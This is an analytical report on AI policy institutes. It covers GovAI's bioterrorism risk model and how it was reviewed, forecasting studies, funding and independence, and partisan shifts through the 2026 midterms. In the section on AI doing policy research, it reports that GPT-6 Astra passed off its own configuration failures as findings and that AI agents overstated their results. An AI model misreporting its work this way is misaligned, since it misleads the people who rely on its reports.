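GovAI puts its reports through double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers should not know each other's names. That is hard to achieve in such a small field. Righetti thanks two reviewers, one of whom he also lists among the people who had discussed the work with him. CSET's reports usually thank outside reviewers by name, so readers can judge the reviewers' expertise but not whether they agreed with the conclusions.

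Institutes usually publish op-eds, newsletter posts and comments to government without outside review. The lack of review matters more for a model with dozens of assumptions than for a short legal argument that any lawyer can check.

### How GovAI estimated the risk of bioterrorism

AI companies test how well their models answer hard questions about biology, but a test score does not tell a government how many people might die. Righetti tried to convert one into the other for a single danger, in which one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. He multiplied six numbers:

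1. how many people have the relevant education and enough money for equipment;
2. the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
3. the share of those who could also carry out an attack without getting caught;
4. the share who would try in a given year;
5. the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people; and
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

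He then supposed that AI had passed two thresholds. In a trial, it would raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also help graduates write attack plans that expert judges considered satisfactory. He concluded that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

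The table gives his main inputs. Where AI changes a number, the current value comes first. The last column is the product of the other numbers in the row and his 20 percent estimate of the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.

| Group | People | Could make the virus | Could carry out an attack | Would try in a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 in a million | 0.12% → 0.24% |
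| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 in a million | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 in a million | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The rows add up to 0.16 percent now and 1.14 percent with AI. Righetti's totals differ slightly because he ran simulations that drew each input at random from a range.

If AI changed only the graduates' success in the laboratory, which the imagined trial would measure, the total would rise to just 0.47 percent. About two-thirds of the full increase Righetti estimates therefore comes from other assumptions. Righetti assumes that AI would also double the biologists' success rate, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without a PhD twice as likely to try. These are reasonable guesses, but a trial of graduates would not test them.

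The AI's help with planning adds nothing to the total because Righetti assumed that the newcomers' lower ability would roughly cancel it out, so he left the third input unchanged. His tables label this input as the share of people who would get caught, but his totals come out roughly right only if it is the share who would succeed. The mislabeling does not affect the results, but the reviewers apparently missed it.

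His results also imply a death toll for each epidemic:

12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

But he puts deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, which would mean about 21,000 extra deaths a year instead of 12,000. Most likely, 2.5 million is an average, raised by a small chance of an enormous epidemic, while his yearly totals are medians. Expected deaths normally means an average, so 12,000 is probably too low on his own assumptions. The uncertainty is much larger than this discrepancy, since his 90 percent range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

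### What did the reviewers add?

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) then gave estimates. The whole panel's median was 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it, while the specialists' median was 5,000 without AI and 7,000 with it. AI therefore added 12,000 deaths a year in Righetti's estimate, 6,000 in the panel's and 2,000 in the specialists'.

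He calls the medians similar, which is fair for such uncertain numbers. But a government would weigh the extra deaths against the cost of safeguards. At his value of $8.75 million per life, those deaths would cost $105 billion by his estimate and $17.5 billion by the specialists'.

The panel's agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone had read his draft before answering. The review is more useful for finding disagreements. Some participants gave non-overlapping ranges for the same input. One doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems, and another expected the cost of equipment to limit the increase.

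### What forecasters got wrong

GovAI had already helped with a larger survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, who estimated how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. They also considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median specialist's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments.

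Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second level, on long written questions about biological threats.

The survey's findings on safeguards may be more useful to governments. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their models harder to misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

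Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks like those involved in making a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models with safety filters switched off, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

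In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent. Superforecasters came closest, at 16 percent. Virologists knew the work best but were furthest off, at 40 percent.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and the AI group got further through most of the steps. The results are consistent with AI raising the success rate by roughly 11 percentage points, just above the threshold in the GovAI model. Today's models are also much more capable than those of mid-2025. But the trial was well designed. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure beforehand, so they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. Reviewers who see only the finished paper can seldom detect that kind of selection.

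Parry and colleagues' participants also put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The earlier specialists had said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI passed a virology test, and it had passed by the time Parry's participants answered. The two groups were different, but the low estimate suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical AI poorly predict what they will think once it exists.

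### Do the same people keep checking one another?

Righetti helped to write the forecasting survey and was a senior author of the laboratory trial. He used the survey for some of his model's inputs, to check its results, and to choose the superforecasters who reviewed the model. If the survey was wrong, these checks could make the model look more accurate than it is. This kind of circularity arises easily in small fields. But he also used outside evidence, including terrorism cases and the history of epidemics, and he put the model online so that anyone can change the inputs.

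The choice of experts can also affect the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its specialists from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already take the danger seriously. But it also recruited faculty from leading biology laboratories, and the superforecasters, who had no special stake in the subject, gave similar answers. Righetti chose reviewers who were easy to reach, but he deliberately included people who had published different views.

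Some critics think the warnings, and the policies based on them, go further than the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by researchers from universities and AI companies, found that language models at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also called for better models of how access to information leads to harm.

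The blog post *how to solve ai biosecurity* replies that the review relied partly on an OpenAI test, and that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. The laboratory trial then gave the skeptics some support. Righetti's model is a reasonable attempt at what the skeptics had asked for, and his recommendations do not go far beyond it. He considers today's risk much smaller than other public health priorities and favors targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

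Another complaint is that institutes publish too quickly to review their work properly. But careful research can be out of date by the time it appears. Righetti's reviewers answered in March and April 2025, but GovAI did not publish the model until December. The trial's results came out six months after it ended, by which time companies had released better AI models. An institute can reasonably publish early if it makes the uncertainty clear and corrects its mistakes, though legislators who have already quoted a number may never see the correction.

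### Can AI do policy research?

AI could shorten these delays. RAND wants its AI analysts to do its AI center's research "at machine speed and scale". Researchers already use AI for parts of their work. CSET had a language model sort contract notices, and Righetti used an AI system to judge how much effort terrorists had put into different preparations. This is fairly safe if a person checks a sample of the answers, though critics objected when the Tony Blair Institute based its estimates of time savings on GPT-4's judgments.

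Whole research tasks are harder. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they use for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

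In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on the length of their responses, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A policymaker who read only the summary would be unable to notice the mistake.

Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task.

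*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) describes a further test in November. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so an institute that used AI to write its reports could not rely on AI to review them.

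AI agents can also exaggerate their success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a method for training AI models. The best achieved 15 percent of the improvement from a method people recently developed, but the agents' write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could catch this because it had measured the improvement itself. Few policy questions have answers this easy to measure, so institutes that use AI to produce more reports will need more people to check them.

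## Who pays for the research, and how independent is it?

Most institutes that study only AI depend on donations, and a large share of that money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Even careful research can give policymakers a lopsided picture, because some reports are never written for lack of a donor, and reviewers can only catch errors in the reports that are.

### Coefficient Giving and its allies

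Coefficient Giving mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and says it changed its name because it now works with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has worried for years that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, shares that worry and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

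| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy for nearly all of it | More than $100 million | 2019 to 2025 |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | At least $39.5 million in six gifts | From April 2023 |
| RAND and METR, for Canary | The Audacious Project | About $38 million | October 2024 |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | At least $15.8 million | 2020 to June 2025 |
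| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | $15.3 million | January 2024 to April 2025 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $1 million | 2025 |
| GovAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $756,000 | 2025 |
| Tony Blair Institute | Larry Ellison's foundation | At least £257 million, given or promised | Since 2021 |

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened and $42 million in 2021, according to *Politico*'s *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). CSET said the arrangement let its researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term project deadlines.

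Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were tied to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. When it gave $5.5 million in April 2023, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work and let him decide how to spend the money. It gave another $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) describes a gift of $10.5 million that October, which Matheny divided among a training program, RAND's graduate school, a China research center and a research fund. Three more gifts followed. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny put the largest, $6 million, into the Technology and Security Policy Center. Although small compared with RAND's federal contracts, the total is large compared with the budget of any institute that studies only AI.

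METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says that about $17 million of the funding for Canary, the project that tests models for dangerous abilities, was for METR. That presumably left about $21 million for RAND, which credits the Audacious Project but does not name the donors behind it.

Open Philanthropy listed ten grants to GovAI up to February 2025, worth $13 million. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, added $2.8 million (*GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*, 2025). The true total is higher because Open Philanthropy also made a grant in May 2025. Even without that grant, the 2025 grants equal about half of what GovAI spent that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's gifts, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* and *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, are much smaller.

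IAPS depends on the same funder. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million in January 2024 and another $828,000 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $11.5 million over two years, which should run out around April 2027.

The Future of Life Institute has less need to please funders because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that it valued at about $665 million.

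### Companies, other foundations and governments

Technology companies and their founders support some of the same institutes. CSET lists the Musk Foundation and Google's charity, Google.org, among donors of $1 million to $10 million. A safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, gave less than $500,000. Microsoft, Apple and Scale AI each gave less than $200,000.

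CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among the donors for 2025. CSET may still have been spending earlier grants from Open Philanthropy, which covered the period to 2025. But the only gifts of $1 million or more that CSET received that year came from an individual, Craig Falls, and from the charity of a company whose models CSET studies.

Google has also named R Street, the Cato Institute and ITIF among the groups it supports, along with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which often wants stricter rules. Google does not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much any of these groups depends on its money.

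The biggest gifts from a technology founder went to the Tony Blair Institute, from Larry Ellison's foundation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and the *New Statesman* totalled the foundation's gifts and pledges to the institute in 2025. That February, Ellison, whose company Oracle sells databases, told Blair on stage in Dubai that Britain's health data was too fragmented. Soon afterwards the institute published a paper that criticised the same fragmentation and called for a national data library. The institute denies promoting Oracle's interests. Labour had already promised a national data library in its 2024 manifesto, so the paper's timing is weak evidence that Ellison influenced it.

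Older foundations such as Hewlett, Sloan and Rockefeller also pay for AI policy research. In Europe, many rights groups rely on the European AI & Society Fund, a joint fund with 17 partners. The fund received a record 325 proposals in 2025 and gave out €2.4 million in new funding, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026). It supported 60 organizations that year, according to its annual report. IAPS alone receives roughly twice that €2.4 million each year from its largest grant. American rights groups have better prospects, since ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised in October 2025 to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people.

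Governments pay mostly through contracts, as at RAND, though Britain's AI Security Institute also funds CLTR's count of AI incidents.

### How can money affect findings without an order?

Donors seldom need to tell an institute what to conclude, because they can fund institutes that already share their concerns, and those will grow while others stay small. IAPS's largest grant was for general support, so IAPS could have spent it on almost any AI question. But the grant came from a program on risks from advanced AI, and IAPS's leaders would know what the program's staff hope to see before they renew the grant.

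Hiring makes funders' influence last. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI about $3 million specifically to bring people into the field. People who already worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to apply for these fellowships, and some of them later choose the next fellows, so skeptics can become rare even if no one turns them away.

Fear of losing a grant can also lead managers to discourage criticism. In 2017 the Washington think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn, who ran its research on monopolies, two months after he praised a European fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, and from his family's foundation. The *New York Times* reported that New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, had earlier emailed Lynn urging him to think about how he was endangering other people's funding.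 She denied that Google had forced him out and blamed his conduct toward colleagues. Even if she was right, the email shows that she was worried about a donor's reaction. Schmidt also gave CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025.

### What have studies measured?

The best evidence on advice to governments comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues. The paper matched donations from large companies' foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules. Soon after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. When these grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's position.

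The donation may have changed the nonprofit's position, or it may have helped a nonprofit that already agreed with the company to speak up. Either way, an official could mistake the company's ally for an independent source.

*Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Justin Farrell, 2016) covers more than 40,000 texts written over 20 years by 164 think tanks and other groups that cast doubt on climate change. Groups funded by ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations were more likely to write polarizing texts, and they emphasized different themes from the other groups. But donors may have chosen groups that already wrote this way.

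Medicine has much more data on how sponsorship affects research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that those sponsored by manufacturers reported favorable results 27 percent more often than others, and favorable conclusions 34 percent more often. Authors have more freedom in policy research than in a drug trial, so the effect could be larger there, but the medical evidence doesn't establish that.

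Public employers can create similar pressures. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo et al., 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. Central bank researchers found larger benefits than academics did, and those who found larger effects on output tended to have better careers afterwards.

These studies do not cover AI institutes, but a researcher could apply Bertrand's method to the public responses to the White House's request for information on its AI Action Plan. The researcher could check whether institutes' comments resemble those of their corporate donors, and whether the resemblance grew after a gift.

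### The accusation against Open Philanthropy

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is the best-known attack on this funding. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for fellowships that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon then paid the salaries of fellows in Congress, federal departments and think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity.

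Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that the new laws would regulate. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would distract Congress from bias and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would protect the leading companies from competition.

The ties to AI companies were real. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps choose the company's directors. Matheny left the trust that December, and Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. But Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic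 in 2025.

Horizon replied that it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about AI or send them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the program would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than start-ups.

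Levine's argument fits the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on companies with billions in revenue. It fits licensing less well, because a newcomer would need a license as soon as it caught up. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June, so the network was not simply repeating the company's position.

In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, RAND's Jeff Alstott emailed members of the Omidyar Network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, that it was "not a RAND report", and that it should stay off the public internet. The plan went well beyond the reporting duties that Matheny suggested to senators that month. RAND said that Alstott wanted secrecy because the plan was unfinished, and that no funder could influence RAND's analysis.

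The article is strong evidence that one donor funded many of the people advising Washington on AI, but it does not show that they would have given different advice without the money. Open Philanthropy liked Alstott's and Matheny's field of work before it paid RAND for more of it, so their agreement could just as easily be a reason for the gift as a result of it.

### Do safety-minded institutes serve Anthropic?

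By 2026 critics had narrowed the accusation to Anthropic. Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that the company's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. Critics also say that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hold back its rivals. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle (2026), "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

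Two of the institutes' main donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic in a 2021 round that Tallinn led. Both have also paid for work at GovAI and RAND. But Open Philanthropy made its first grants to CSET and GovAI in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed, so its funding cannot have begun as a way to help the company.

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from his stake in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. This addresses the suspicion that he wants to enrich himself, but it also ties the money available for future grants to Anthropic's value, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts close to $1 trillion. An institute that called for a rule ruinous to Anthropic would threaten part of its own donor's budget. There is no public evidence that an institute has held back for this reason, but the incentive exists.

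Anthropic also spends directly on politics. Earle reports that it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Public First is linked to policy research through Brad Carson, who helped found it in 2025 and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which analyzes AI bills.

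Other accusations rest mostly on association. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety groups to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation. Its case against METR is partly that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. METR's tests could be accurate even if all of that is true. A better criticism would compare METR's results with those of testers who have no connection to Anthropic.

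Funding ties can also suggest influence where there is none. Longterm Wiki lists a $189,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to the conservative Foundation for American Innovation in 2023. The foundation later backed location checks on chips, and one of its researchers backed the FRONTIER Act, but the reasons they gave are enough to explain both positions without the grant.

### Do technology companies buy favorable research?

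Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The donors include Anthropic and OpenAI's leaders, and they often backed opposing candidates. The donations show how much the companies care about policy, but they are poor evidence that anyone has bought research.

The American Edge Project, which publishes polls and papers warning against tough rules for American technology companies, started with $4 million from Facebook, now Meta. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had paid professors between $5,000 and $400,000 for work that supported its positions, and that some had shown the company drafts. A watchdog group, Campaign for Accountability, listed 329 such papers. Google objected that the list included researchers with only distant ties to the company, and pointed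 out that its rival Oracle had funded the group.

OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about its in-house research. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left the company after warning that its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of the economic research team's work. A company's economists are hardly independent, but policymakers studying AI's effect on jobs often rely on data that only the company has.

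Think tanks do not always agree with the companies that fund them. Nvidia gave CSET between $1,000 and $14,999 in 2025, and CSET's researchers continued to argue for tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China. The gift was so small, though, that this is weak evidence of independence. R Street's opposition to strict rules is equally hard to interpret, because it would probably have opposed many of the same bills without Google's support.

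### What do the safeguards miss?

Donor lists are the most common safeguard, but they vary widely in detail. Epoch AI publishes the amount and month of each gift of at least $70,000. CSET publishes ranges up to "$10,000,000+", so its list does not show that one donor had given nearly $100 million. Even a complete list shows only who gave money, and it may not identify the original donor when the money passes through an intermediary such as the Audacious Project.

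Some institutes refuse company money. AI Now accepts no corporate donors, and IAPS takes nothing from for-profit organizations. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, rules out only "primary" funding from companies and governments, so it can still accept smaller gifts. Before GovAI became independent, it said that it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organizations, which left it free to accept them later. None of these rules stops a company's founders or investors from giving their own money, and none covers non-financial help. A 2025 study by GovAI and others estimated how much of companies' work AI could affect, and two of its co-authors had developed the original method at OpenAI.

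CSET's staff must report outside interests to their managers, who record them in an internal register and review it twice a year. A researcher with a conflict may have to disclose it in a report or leave a project. Outsiders cannot see the register, and it covers employees' interests, not the center's dependence on a donor. Overlapping positions are another problem. Helen Toner runs CSET and sits on GovAI's board, so a person reviewing one institute's work for the other may be judging a colleague's work.

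Firewalls are meant to keep donors from influencing research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* lets it take money from a broad range of sources but keeps its staff in control of sponsored work. RAND has similar rules. Matheny, not Open Philanthropy, decided how to spend the gifts to RAND, which protects against a donor who wants a particular finding. But Open Philanthropy gave to RAND because of Matheny, and a firewall cannot prevent a donor from funding a leader whose judgment it already trusts.

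An institute with several funders can keep operating if it loses one. GovAI's main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which all take catastrophic risk from AI very seriously. They might not all withdraw at once, but they are likely to overlook the same questions. CSET has a more varied group of funders, including Google and the Hewlett Foundation, which are unlikely to object to the same report.

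## How have the organizations adapted to party politics since 2025?

An institute that only one party trusts loses much of its audience when the other party wins. Donald Trump's return in January 2025 brought new people into every agency that deals with AI, and Democrats will take over Congress in January 2027. A research program on chips or biological weapons can outlast both changes, so its researchers need contacts in both parties.

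Each party invites its own witnesses to congressional hearings, and the majority usually invites more. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings as a "Minority Witness" at a hearing led by Republican Nancy Mace, but gives no such label to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation. The label shows which party invited Turner Lee, not her views. But an institute whose staff appear only as one party's guests will get fewer invitations when that party loses its majority.

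Some organizations put people from both parties on their boards, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment. GovAI does not. According to GovAI, its five board members at the end of 2024 came from universities, RAND and CSET, and none was a former politician. More commonly, organizations help offices of both parties. For example, a Republican chairman spoke at CSET's conference, and Senate Democrats cited its researchers. Institutes also use words that neither party dislikes, such as "security" and "evaluation", and write papers with groups of a different political leaning.

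### From the Action Plan to the accord

The White House released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan is 28 pages long and lists more than 90 federal actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats winning the AI race as a matter of national security and the economy.

The plan called for better tests of AI models, more research on how they work internally, and stronger biosecurity, so institutes that studied these subjects could offer to help carry out the president's policy. Rights groups had a harder time because the plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks.

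The plan's main staff drafter was Dean Ball, who had worked at the free-market Mercatus Center before joining the White House science office. Soon after the plan came out, he left for the Foundation for American Innovation. CSET alumni had played a similar role under President Biden. Ball's Carnegie paper on frontier companies shows that he did not simply oppose regulation.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gave testing specialists something practical to advise on, but the administration did not publish its review framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for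 the framework in September, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing a law and that the public should be able to oversee the government's reviews.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

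The accord made safety a more respectable subject among Republicans. In February 2025 Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Nineteen months later the conservative site Townhall celebrated the accord in *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026). But because of the accord, opponents of a law can now also argue for waiting to see whether the companies keep their promises.

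### How IAPS and GovAI changed their wording

Although IAPS was founded to reduce AI's risks, it began its March 2025 comment on the Action Plan with American leadership and warned that Chinese developers were only about six months behind. The comment said AI might eventually exceed human abilities in many areas relevant to defense, but did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The institute's late 2026 home page says it studies everything "from today's most advanced models to potential AGI and superintelligence".

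The recommendations changed less than the wording. Near the end of its 2025 comment, IAPS asked NIST to develop tests for deception, scheming and the ability to automate AI research. These abilities worry people who fear losing control of AI, but IAPS presented them as matters of national security. Automated research was one bullet point in the comment, but by late 2026 IAPS was featuring a report on how to steer such research toward safety and security, alongside its work on chip controls.

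IAPS's home page and its comment to the White House also have different readers, so they would probably differ somewhat even if IAPS's priorities had not changed. Donors and job applicants visit the home page, while IAPS wrote the comment for an administration that had asked how to keep America dominant.

GovAI's annual reports have the same readers each year, so they make a fairer comparison.

| Subject | 2024 report | 2025 report |
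|---|---|---|
| US policy | "Comparatively less time" with US policymakers, mostly on NIST's standards and export controls | A separate line of research, two visiting researchers hired for it, and a first fellowship in Washington |
| Labor | Helped to develop a method for estimating which work AI could affect | Applied the method to companies and studied what the Labor Department should measure |
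| Data centers and compute | Studied computing power and cloud providers as ways to govern AI | Compared the cost of data centers in the United States and the Emirates |
| Dangers in the director's introduction | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, lost jobs, political speech, overreliance and loss of control | "Economic dislocation" and threats to national security |

The row on computing power shows the clearest change, from studying how to use it to govern AI to studying where it is cheapest to build. The labor research changed less. Its 2025 estimate was that language models could directly affect 17 percent of the tasks at an average American company, or 47 percent if companies partly built the models into their software. The director's 2025 introduction no longer mentioned losing control of AI, although GovAI still had teams working on companies' safety frameworks and on dangerous uses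 of AI.

In its 2024 report, written just after Trump's election and before the Action Plan, GovAI had already announced its plan to do more American work. The election may have influenced the plan, but an institute based in Britain had good reason to pay more attention to the country where most leading AI companies are.

The Action Plan directed the Labor Department to improve how it measures AI's effects on jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation posted GovAI's paper on how to do this on its website. This helps GovAI reach conservative officials who might not otherwise read its reports, and it gives the foundation work by economists who have studied the subject for years.

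### Attacks from the right

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Other critics made similar accusations about the donors behind safety-minded institutes. RAND and CSET were easy to criticize because their former staff had held senior posts under Biden, and RAND had helped with the executive order that Trump revoked. A Republican official could reasonably see both organizations as the previous administration's advisers.

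Election spending has made the problem worse. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), by Kate Gage of the progressive Higher Ground Institute, reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favored safety rules or opposed the industry's influence spent $44.4 million. Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, deliberately backed candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, while the Democrats won.

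Republicans lost nearly everywhere that night, so the results are weak evidence of how voters saw those candidates' views on AI. The losses still leave safety groups with fewer Republican allies than they had hoped for. Tax law keeps the institutes out of campaigns, but ARI's president helped found Public First, and critics will not always distinguish AI safety research from political spending in the name of AI safety.

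### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* that the outgoing Congress had mostly promoted AI, while Democrats plan many bills on AI systems and data centers. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026), who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

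In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition, but he admits that nothing about Trump is certain.

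The victory therefore helps groups that want regulation, but Republicans still matter. The institutes that spent 2025 learning how to talk to them may be especially useful in finding those extra votes.

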